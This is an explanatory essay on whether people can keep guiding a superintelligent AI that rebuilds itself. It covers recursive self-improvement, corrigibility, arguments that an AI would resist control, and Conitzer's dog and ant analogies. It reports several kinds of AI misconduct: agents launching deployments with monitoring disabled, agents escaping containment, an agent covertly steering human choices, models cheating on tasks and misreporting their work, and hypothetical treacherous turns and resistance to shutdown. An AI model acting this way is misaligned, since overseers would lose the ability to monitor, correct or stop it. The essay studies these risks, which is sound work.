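# Whether humans can guide a superintelligent AI that can restructure its own mind

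## What it means to guide a mind that can change itself

Changes to computer programs have mostly been made by people, who write a new version, test it and install it without any involvement from the old program. This is starting to change because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether people could still direct a system that was far more capable than its makers and could rebuild itself.

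Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own, and the agent keeps submitting patches it has not tested. It finds the pattern in its own records and proposes a remedy. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through three versions of such an agent, in which each proposal is judged against external acceptance criteria. Suppose instead that an engineer must approve or refuse each one.

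In the first version, the agent proposes adding a line to its own instructions that tells it to run the tests before submitting. The engineer can read the line and knows roughly what it will do. In the second, the agent proposes a new rule for choosing the examples on which later versions of it will train, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. She can read this rule too, but she is approving a model that does not exist yet. In the third, the agent proposes replacing the procedure it uses to produce such rules. The current procedure makes a single adjustment based on a count of failures, while the new one would search through several candidate rules. The trial runs look good. If she approves the change, the new procedure will determine the rules for choosing training examples, and those examples will shape agents that she has no way to inspect today.

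The agent might instead be much better than she is at every part of this work. It would explain the change more clearly and forecast the results more accurately than she could, and if she refused the change, her company would forgo a gain that a competitor might take. Would her signature still direct the agent in any way?

An AI of that kind would be a superintelligence if it were as strong in other fields as in this one. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field. A chess engine does not qualify because it can only play chess, but a system that outdid the best people at chip design, contract law, molecular biology and persuasion would. Nobody has built one, and the AI systems of 2026 exceed human ability only at some tasks. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks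 the model to make that code run faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about fifty-two-fold. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison with the researcher matters more than the number. Anthropic also reports that Claude remains well behind people at choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

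The same exercise has a simple evaluator (the test, score or proof requirement that decides whether a change stays). Anthropic sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so a rewrite that runs fast but fails the checks does not count.

### Why nobody can read off a model's goals

The engineer cannot look inside the agent and see its goals, because of how models are trained. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the developers set the model tasks, score its attempts (often using another AI), and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour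 more likely. They may write down the principles they want the model to follow and score its attempts against those. But training changes the weights in whatever way raises the scores, and the engineer cannot find a goal written out anywhere in the list.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but nobody can describe how the whole model works in a way that people can fully understand.

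People mostly infer a model's goals from its behavior, but behavior in tests is weak evidence because two models with different goals can behave alike in every situation tested. Standard alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that these tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

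### Four ways an AI could restructure itself

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI makes to its own weights, code, memory, goals or way of learning, or builds into a successor. A coding agent that writes itself a reminder and discards it after one patch has not modified itself. Self-modifications fall into four groups, and the state of each in 2026 is quite different.

The most direct way for an AI to restructure its own mind would be to edit its weights, knowing what each edit would do. No system does this at will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers on superintelligence, acknowledge in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that present AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change. An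 AI might become able to read and edit its weights, or it might work out how to build a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself.

An AI can also change weights indirectly, by contributing to training runs as its human colleagues do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents at the leading companies already write research code, filter training text and supply scores in the later stages of training. Pachocki admits that the results of large runs sometimes surprise even the people in charge of them.

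Editing the code and memory around a model is far easier, and it happens routinely. A language model by itself only turns text into text. A surrounding program makes it an agent by giving it instructions, keeping its notes and running its tools, and all of this is ordinary text and code. Agents store memories and revise their standing instructions, and some research programs rewrite their own source code and keep the versions that score well. A person can at least compare the old and new files to see what changed.

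The engineer's second and third proposals belong to another group, changes in how an AI learns. Pu and colleagues make the differences exact. Write h for what the system has learned to do, B for the choices that govern its learning (which examples, which objective, which method of adjustment) and U for the procedure that revises B. In each cycle the system first learns a new version of h, call it h′, from fresh experience under the current B. Then U takes the current B, the new h′ and some feedback F on how earlier attempts went, and returns both a new B and a new U:

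(B′, U′) = U(B, h′, F)

The instruction to run tests changes h, the rule for choosing examples changes B, and the search through candidate rules changes U. Pu and colleagues call self-improvement recursive only when the system revises U and uses the revised version in later cycles. Some research systems now do this on a small scale. Pu and colleagues find that evaluators have focused on whether capability rose, and have less often checked in the same system whether its constraints held and whether anyone could still intervene.

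Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-modification in which each version also improves the process that makes the next one. The coding agent would be doing this if its new search procedure found better rules and also, some cycles later, a better search procedure. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet."

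The last way an AI can restructure itself is to design a successor, which may be a changed version of itself or a new AI. If Claude worked out the architecture and training of the next Claude, that model would be its successor. In 2026 this happens in part. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that entered the company's codebase, and that in August it "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved. Anthropic found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of this work that it measured. Present systems also still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026),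 whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

*When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a disagreement over what to call these developments. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop behind the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964. Others see people using new tools in work that people still direct. Both can be right, because there is a feedback loop and people are part of it for now.

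### Three parts of guidance

Guidance is human influence on what an AI becomes. The people inside the loop exercise it by setting the AI's goals, judging proposed changes to it, and stopping or reversing those changes. OpenAI describes its own research similarly in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), which says that people there choose what the research should aim at, select which ideas and findings to pursue, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, halt or release a system. OpenAI is vouching for itself, but Pistillo and colleagues, who are much more worried, agree that people still set the higher-level direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions for now.

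People can have some kinds of guidance over an AI and lack others. For example, an AI could carry out every task its overseers gave it but also switch off the monitor they use to watch it. The overseers could then set at least its tasks, and perhaps its goals, but might have trouble stopping it. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

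An AI could also submit every change for approval and stop whenever anyone told it to, while its overseers (the people or trusted AIs that judge its work) understood too little of the changes for their approval to mean anything. A trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues gives some evidence of how easily this can happen. In 86% of cases, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen the same option unaided, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the agent. But even a much smaller effect would matter to the engineer, who hears about the third proposal mainly from the agent that made it.

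Stopping an AI can be slow, even though it looks like the simplest part of guiding one. In one incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reversing a change is harder still, because someone must have kept the earlier version and must know what else the change has affected. For example, a company can shut down an agent and still have a newer model trained on data that the agent selected.

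Whether stopping an AI works also depends on the AI's own dispositions. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it is disposed to accept, rather than work against, correction, modification or shutdown by its overseers. For example, an agent behaves corrigibly if it halts halfway through a job when an overseer tells it to and leaves no hidden copy running. Manipulating the overseer into never giving the order is not corrigible, even if the agent never openly disobeys.

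Developers might try to build the parts of guidance into the system so that they hold whatever the agent's dispositions. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) sketches an agent that may propose changes to its memory, skills, instructions and even weights, but cannot write to its permissions, the evaluator's rules, the audit records or the shutdown mechanism. Those run under a separate administrative identity and, for high-risk systems, behind a separate security boundary. This division is sensible, but it has not been implemented, and it keeps the evaluator and the shutdown mechanism under human control only as long as the agent cannot get past the boundary. Agents with strong hacking skills have already got around restrictions meant to contain them, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, even though those agents were not superintelligent.

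### Before and after an AI can rebuild itself

No AI system in 2026 can completely remake itself without human help, which gives people a large advantage. If a model turns out to be careless or deceitful, its developers can retrain it. Human guidance depends on this until an AI can restructure itself. After that, the AI could also make such changes, and whatever its developers had built into it would last only as long as the AI kept it.

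Yudkowsky and Soares put great weight on whether an AI can change itself. They argue that an AI that fixes its flaws will fix what it counts as flaws. They imagine one that happens to have something like human curiosity and decides, on reflection, to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. In their view, an afternoon of such reflection might undo all the early progress that engineers had made towards humane goals. This is a prediction about minds that nobody has observed, but the distinction it relies on is sound, because success at shaping a model that cannot rebuild itself does not prove that engineers could shape one that can.

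Giving the AI good values in the earlier period, while people still can, would not by itself let them guide it later. An AI with excellent values that accepted no further correction might treat people very well, but they would not be guiding it, and if its makers had got one of those values slightly wrong, nobody could fix it. Pachocki wants future AIs to hold human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them, but also wants a way of automating AI research that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". Even if the work of the earlier period goes well, it remains an open question whether people can stay part of that process once the AI restructures itself better than they could.

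There is no sharp boundary between the two periods. An AI may rewrite its instructions years before it can read its weights, and people can lose control without any AI taking it from them. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research themselves, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to identify and fix problems. An engineer who has not trained a model herself for two years may be unable to judge the third proposal, even if the agent proposing it hides nothing.

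## The argument that a capable enough AI would exclude human direction

The best-known argument about superintelligence predicts that a capable enough AI would end human direction whatever its own goals were, because direction would get in the way of almost any goal. This differs from the case of an engineer who loses her guidance through neglect because she can no longer judge her agent's proposals. Several writers developed the argument over some sixty years, and the earliest of them attached a condition that later quotations often omit.

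### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion". He thought the result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

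Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the idea its familiar form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

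Quotations of the passage often omit the proviso. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, ends its quotation just before it in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains about such omissions in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book. Barrat takes the proviso to mean that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so they would have to ask it. But its answer is only worth having if it is already docile, because a machine that wanted to escape control could not be trusted to advise them. Good's argument therefore leaves open whether people could still guide the machine, which depends on whether it is docile before anyone consults it.

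Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998, according to a biographical note that Barrat found, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reproduced the proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but put no faith in it. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool. He expected a "runaway beyond any hope of control", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines and using only the results that people had examined. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which your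 masters confine you to your house and think a million times more slowly than you do, so you get a year of thought for every 32 seconds of theirs. He argued that within a few years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

Vinge's prisoner has an obvious motive, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro tried to explain why a machine would have one too. His *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Even if nobody gives it any hostility or fear of death, the robot will resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and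 acquire resources, because these help it win more games.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied this idea to human guidance. He wrote in the preface that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, it "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences", so people would probably get only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares applied the argument to present methods of building AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

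### Four premises

Put together, these texts give an argument with four premises:

1. The AI can change itself.
2. It has reason to change itself.
3. Human direction would hinder its aims.
4. It can prevent or ignore human direction.

The conclusion is that it will exclude human direction.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition for a superintelligence, since designing AI is one of the things it does better than people. Developers might still deny it access to its own code, but Omohundro doubts that this restriction would hold for long, since an intelligent machine would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. It could build other agents to do what it is not allowed to do itself, or write a new layer of software on top of its code and modify that layer instead. A ban on editing its own code also wouldn't prevent it from building successors.

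Premise 2 rests on comparing the one-time effort of improving an AI's reasoning with the benefit to everything the AI does afterwards. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible, but hardly anyone would build those on purpose. Omohundro himself raises a more serious qualification: if a modification accidentally changed the AI's goals, the AI would behave badly from then on, judged by its current goals. An AI that understood itself poorly would therefore have a reason to wait before modifying itself. Present models understand their own weights poorly, but a superintelligence might not.

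The third premise carries most of the weight, and a little notation makes it easier to see what it requires. Write A for the set of all plans open to the AI, P for the plans that people would permit, and V(a) for how well a plan a serves the AI's aims. Since every permitted plan is also an open one,

max V(a) for a in P ≤ max V(a) for a in A

In words, the best permitted plan is never better than the best plan overall. This is certain, and it explains why the argument seems to apply to any goal. But premise 3 requires the permitted plan to be strictly worse, by enough to make up for what the AI would lose by resisting. The two plans are equally good if people would permit the AI's favourite plan anyway, or if remaining under human direction is itself part of what V measures, so that a plan loses its value when it cuts people out.

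People might also help the AI find a good plan by telling it something it does not know. An AI doing medical research could need patients to tell it which side effects they can tolerate. This help becomes less valuable as the capability gap (how much more able the overseen system is than its overseer) grows, but it need not lose all its value, particularly if the AI's aims concern what people want.

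The orthogonality thesis, the other main thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*, partly supports this premise and partly weakens it. The thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so intelligence alone would not make an AI benevolent. One of Bostrom's examples of a possible goal is counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. But a superintelligence could also have the goal of acting only under human direction. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence such a goal might be very hard in practice.

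Yudkowsky and Soares think that training would leave an AI with a tangle of strange preferences that nobody chose, and that hardly any of them would be best satisfied in a world where people remained in charge. Even an AI that was indifferent to people would have a reason to stop them, since they could build a competing superintelligence. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that developers would get the goal they wanted, but it doesn't show that almost every goal training could produce would conflict with human direction. Developers select heavily for models that follow instructions, and nobody knows how much of that tendency would survive in a much more capable system.

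Watching how the AI behaves would not settle the matter either. Bostrom (2014), a book excerpt, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI finds a way to fulfil its goal that its makers would hate and conceals the idea until it is too strong for anyone to resist. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) predicted that critics would seize on this reasoning, and it is awkward that good behaviour no longer counts as evidence that the AI is safe. Still, a treacherous turn requires an AI that hides its intentions well from the moment it first has reason to. If an AI forms such intentions while it is still bad at hiding them, people could catch it trying to hide them.

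Premise 4 has stronger and weaker versions. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), which reconstructs Bostrom's argument premise by premise, includes the claim that an early superintelligence would have the means to control every resource on earth, including people. Excluding human direction takes much less. An AI would only have to get past the people responsible for it, perhaps by copying itself somewhere they cannot reach or by persuading them to sign off. Yet even this takes more than intelligence, because an AI runs on hardware that someone owns and supplies with electricity. When Bostrom writes that any attempt to stop the AI will fail, he assumes that it already has a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough of a lead to dominate the world. With that advantage, the claim is true almost by definition, so the open question is whether an AI would get that far ahead.

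Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. Premises 1 and 4 become more plausible as the AI becomes more capable, and premise 2 holds for nearly any goal that someone would bother to build into an AI. Premise 3 depends on the AI's goals, which greater capability does not determine. Omohundro acknowledges this with the qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted".

### Losing guidance over a willing AI

If premise 3 is false and the AI is entirely willing to take direction, it would have no motive to refuse. People could still lose the ability to guide it if it changed faster than they could respond, or if they no longer understood the choices it gave them.

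Speed was already central for Vinge. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, considers an AI that thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person. If an engineer spends four hours on one of its proposals, the AI has had the equivalent of 40,000 hours to think, or more than four and a half years without a break. It could have rethought the proposal many times before she finished. She would then be deciding on plans it had long since abandoned, not on what it would do next.

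But a willing AI could also wait after each proposal until the engineer had signed or refused, so its speed would not deprive her of anything. Guidance would end only if people told it to go ahead without them. Vinge thought they would, because every advance in automation brings such advantages in business and war that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets those advantages first. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects decisions to arrive "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". A parliament that needs two years to pass a law cannot review something that changes weekly unless it first requires the changes to slow down. Continued guidance therefore depends on whether everyone with such an AI would accept the disadvantages of waiting.

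Waiting would not help people who could not understand the choice. Rudnick cites a law of AI proposed by the historian of technology George Dyson, which says that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. This is an aphorism that nobody has proved, and people can direct some things without understanding them. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. They could taste the result and throw away a bad batch. People might have less opportunity to catch and discard bad changes in an AI that was redesigning itself, since the effects of a change could show only after several more had been built on top of it.

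An honest AI would try to explain its proposals. But suppose it has weighed ten thousand considerations and has an hour to present its case to a company's directors. It can discuss perhaps five of those considerations. Even if it chooses them carefully and tells no lies, the directors will be deciding between options that the AI has framed, on grounds that it has selected. They have the same problem as Good's inventors, who must ask the machine how to control it. If the AI is trustworthy, the directors may well decide correctly, but it is hard to say how much of the decision is theirs.

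Making an AI willing to accept human direction therefore achieves less than it first appears to, but it does let people slow things down, which they could not do if the AI refused direction.

### Drexler, Hanson and Erden

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published twenty-six years after Vinge had criticised him, argued that people can automate the development of AI without building any agent that transforms itself. This replaced confinement as his main proposal. One system might propose new architectures, another write the training code and a third test the results, each completing a limited task with limited resources. The technology as a whole would improve recursively and could reach a superintelligent level. But no single system would be working on itself or have any stake in the outcome, and people would decide which products to use.

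Drexler's proposal challenges premise 1. If no agent changes itself, premise 2, which concerns its reasons for doing so, no longer applies. Vinge argued in reply to the younger Drexler that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. Events since 2019 at least partly support him, because customers like to hand over whole jobs and companies now sell agents that accept them. Drexler could answer that a firm can use an agent to book its travel without letting one run its AI research. He does establish that a self-transforming agent is only one way to automate that research, which helps anyone trying to keep people in charge. His proposal does less to keep AI development slow enough and clear enough for people to follow, since a chain of perfectly obedient services could produce new systems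 faster than anyone could review them.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objects to a different part of the argument. In a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he argued that innovation has historically come mostly from many modest improvements spread over many firms, which copy one another and trade, and that a single project very seldom runs far ahead of the whole economy. Hanson also doubts that intelligence depends on a single insight that one team could find first; he thinks of it more as a large collection of useful tools. If he is right, an AI that tried to defy its owners would face other AIs about as capable as itself, many of them working for people with an interest in stopping it.

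Hanson disputes premise 4, in particular its assumption that one AI gets a decisive lead. Yudkowsky replied that a few deep insights could matter more than any number of small ones, and that an AI able to improve its own design would not need the rest of the economy as a firm does. Neither had an actual example of such an AI, and both argued from analogies. But even if Hanson is right that capability would be dispersed among many AIs, this would protect people from a single disobedient machine, not from losing the ability to guide AI in general. Suppose that a hundred firms each own a slowly improving AI. None of the AIs could overpower the others, but a firm could not halt the process by switching off its own, and each firm would have a reason to approve changes quickly. Good described a similar situation in his 1998 remarks about international competition.

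A more recent objection comes from Erden (2025), who observes in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that discussions of self-improving AI tend to portray people as passive onlookers. He blames this on the assumption that AI will always be as opaque as today's neural networks. Erden wants systems that organise what they learn into modules and levels, as a well-designed program or a living body does. Understanding such a system might take several experts, as with any large piece of software, but people could then read and modify its knowledge directly instead of only influencing its behaviour through training. Under those conditions, he argues, human involvement in the AI's improvement would be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability", and an AI that improved without supervision would do so because people had let it.

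Erden mainly addresses the risk that people lose the ability to guide an AI because they cannot understand it. His proposal also somewhat weakens premise 4, since an AI would find it harder to evade people who could read its plans. But the proposal concerns machines that hardly exist, though he cites some early demonstrations. He also argues that current methods cannot support recursive improvement at all. That looks doubtful in 2026, when some research systems already revise their own improvement procedures on a small scale and opaque models do a good part of the work on their successors. If opaque systems achieve recursive improvement first, a comprehensible alternative will have to compete with them.

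A comprehensible AI might also become incomprehensible as it changes. If its evaluator rewards only performance, and a tangled design performs slightly better than a tidy one, successive versions will become more tangled. To prevent this, people would have to keep only the changes that leave the design readable, and accept the loss of performance. Erden is right that they could choose to do this, but they would have to choose it again for every version, and a competitor could choose differently.

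### Is control impossible in principle?

Some writers think all such choices are futile because nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Rudnick quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that people could not punish an AI for breaking a contract if it had stored copies of itself elsewhere. Neither is a proof, but others have tried to give one.

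Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, assembles impossibility results from many fields in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and concludes that people cannot fully control an advanced AI. One of his arguments is a paradox. Suppose someone orders an AI to disobey. If it obeys the order, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. No AI can simply carry out this order. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to a clerk or a soldier. It shows that nobody can have total control, meaning obedience to every order that can be put into words. People who want to set an AI's goals, judge its changes and stop it do not need to give it that order.

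*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, proves that no program can examine every program and input and always say correctly whether running the program would harm people. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. If a perfect harm checker existed, it could be used to do so. For any program T, one could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people if T halts, and only then, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T halts. Since no program can determine this for every T, the checker cannot exist.

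The proof is sound, but it concerns a single checker that works for all possible programs. Developers only need to judge the program they are about to run, and they have some say in how to build it. Programmers have proved important properties of particular pieces of software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, by writing the software so that a proof would be feasible. A checker can also reject every program that it cannot show to be harmless. It will then reject many harmless programs too, but the theorem allows this, and a developer might gladly accept it.

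This is limited comfort to anyone who builds AI with current methods. Nobody has written a definition of harming people that a checker could use, and a trained network is about as different from seL4 as software can be. If an AI can modify itself, a proof about the version people examined would cover later versions only if it also constrained how the AI could produce them. These practical obstacles are serious, but they do not prove impossibility, because a change of design could remove them.

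Rudnick's own argument relies on definitions rather than mathematics. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and controlling it requires being able to limit what it does. Rudnick's fifth premise is that whoever limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. It follows that no human can control one in any possible world. He considers the counterexample of a parasitic fungus that controls the movements of the ants it infects, though it is surely no more intelligent than an ant. He responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences.

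The restriction protects the premise from the fungus example but makes the argument circular. Because a superintelligence is more intelligent than every human, claiming that only an equal can limit it amounts to claiming that no human can, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premise. The premise also seems false. If a superintelligence runs on a single computer, a person could set a mechanical timer to cut the power after an hour. As long as nothing the superintelligence can do within the hour affects the timer, the person has limited it. This may be a poor safeguard in practice, since an AI might talk someone into removing the timer, but Rudnick claims that control is logically impossible, and the example contains no contradiction.

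Rudnick's argument is stronger when he addresses a proposal he attributes to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, that people might give an AI an instruction while it is still weak and have it keep that instruction through every later modification. He denies that this would count as controlling a superintelligence. People would still have influenced what the AI became, but they could not revise the instruction afterwards unless it required the AI to let them.

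## The comparison with a dog guiding a human

The fungus that steers an ant is a rare case of a simple creature controlling one at least as clever, and Rudnick mentions it only to set it aside. Other writers on superintelligence point to a dog and its owner, though in that pair the owner is mostly in control.

A dog can get its owner out of bed at six, end a walk by sitting down, and make her switch brands of food by leaving the bowl full, but it cannot direct what she studies, which career she chooses or what she believes. According to the comparison, people might similarly influence a superintelligence in small matters that they understood, but they could not direct what it became.

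The word "direct" matters because dogs do affect large decisions. An owner may turn down a job in another city because the new flat would have no garden for her dog. The dog changed her career, but it did not steer her, because it never knew about the job. If people influenced a superintelligence only in this way, the AI would be taking them into account, but they would not be guiding it.

The comparison has no single originator, and people have used it to make different points. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, a 1987 interview for the magazine Omni, Liversidge asked the founder of information theory whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could. He saw no limit to what machines might do and could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". He did not sound worried, having just said that he was "rooting for machines". He was talking about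 rank and did not discuss whether a dog can guide its owner.

Klee's *The place of humans in machine society* is more about dependence. His dog Jasper stands crying outside a curtain that he could walk around. Jasper's water comes from a sink he can't operate, his food comes from a container he can't open, and the cars outside follow rules he can't understand. A creature can depend on others like this without being less intelligent than they are, as a patient under anaesthetic does. Anyone who draws a conclusion about guidance from rank or dependence has to explain what the dog's lack of understanding prevents it from doing.

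### Japan or Turkey

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines an owner who wants her dog's opinion on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has never been abroad. It can answer some questions, such as whether to have dinner or go to the park first, but those answers hardly help with the choice of country. Even after the move, the dog will have little idea of what has happened, and even less of what the alternatives were.

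A little probability shows why the answer is useless even though the owner sincerely wants it. Write J for the case in which Japan would suit the dog better, T for the case in which Turkey would, and r for the dog's response, say wagging its tail at the word "Turkey". The response tells the owner something only if

P(r | J) ≠ P(r | T)

For her to learn anything from the wag, the dog must be more likely to wag its tail in one case than in the other. But the dog is reacting to her tone of voice, so it is equally likely to wag its tail in both cases, and she learns nothing. The question about dinner is different, because a hungry dog is much more likely to go to its bowl than one that isn't hungry.

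The owner could do better by breaking the question into parts. She could find out how the dog copes with heat, hours in a crate and a ninth-floor flat, and take its reactions into account. People consult animals and very small children in roughly this way. But she would still choose the questions, weigh the answers against salaries and schools, and make the decision. The dog would only have supplied evidence about itself. A considerate superintelligence could likewise study people and look after them well without letting them guide it.

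Conitzer's example is about an owner's action, but guiding an AI that can modify itself means influencing what it becomes. A closer parallel would be an owner who is considering training as a doctor. The dog would experience the change as long absences and late dinners. It might protest, and she might listen, but it would protest in the same way if she were away playing golf. People in the dog's position could object to the side effects of an AI's self-modification but couldn't assess the modification itself.

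The gap in understanding weakens some parts of guidance more than others. A dog can stop a walk without knowing where the walk leads, so stopping requires the least understanding. Stopping at the right moment requires more, because a dog that refuses to get into the car may be avoiding the vet or missing a day at the beach, without knowing which.

Conitzer does not predict that people will end up in the dog's position. He arrived at the example after a workshop on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead, where participants proposed conditions ranging from fixing software vulnerabilities to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes, and he sorts those outcomes into three levels, setting aside the possibility that the process fizzles out.

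At the first level, the AI is a much stronger version of today's systems. It hacks computers and proves theorems with ease but mostly stays in the digital world. At the second level, it also acts in the physical world, running factories and building robots, but it still reasons in terms that people can understand. At the third level, it thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way, and people see things changing around them but cannot understand what is happening. The comparison with a dog applies to this third level. Conitzer does not know which level is likely, and he is not sure that anyone has thought about it much.

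People could also lose the ability to guide the AI at the first two levels, for reasons other than missing concepts. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who learns that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. The judge understands both bail and risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to the program anyway, people will find it hard to disagree with a superhuman AI about a still more capable successor. The comparison with a dog does not help with this problem, because dogs do not defer to expert opinion.

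### Humans who obey ants

Pessimists about superintelligence usually fear that it would refuse direction. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer sets that fear aside to see what problems remain. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and writes a series of short memoirs narrated by these humans. The humans never rebel, and their actions are supposed to be what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, but something still goes wrong in each memoir.

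In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, and they are otherwise free to act as they like. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, then release each animal beside a colony and spear it, sometimes after it has eaten many ants. AI researchers are familiar with this kind of failure, in which an AI can do great harm by maximising a poor measure of what people want. In most versions of the story, people could have foreseen the problem, but Conitzer's ants could not, because they cannot understand what a farm is, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

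An obvious remedy, permitting only actions that the ants recognise, can rule out help that they need. Conitzer tries this rule in another memoir, in which a fungus is killing the colonies. The humans understand the disease and steer infected ants away from the others, which an ant can recognise. An antifungal drug might stop the disease, but the rule forbids it because it is too far beyond anything ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

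In another arrangement, the humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and must protect whatever the ants care about most, but are free in everything else. They fill Mars and many other planets with laboratories that study how to keep the ants safe from dangers such as meteorites and volcanoes, and they plan to move the Earth as the sun ages. The ants survive, but nobody may ever change the structure of an ant hill or take one into space, even if the ants might have liked to spread.

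In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences rules that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time would pass slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Engineers then build the spaceships. The Council has given up asking the ants, and Conitzer doubts that the question of what they would want has an answer, since ants who understood relativity would be very different from real ants.

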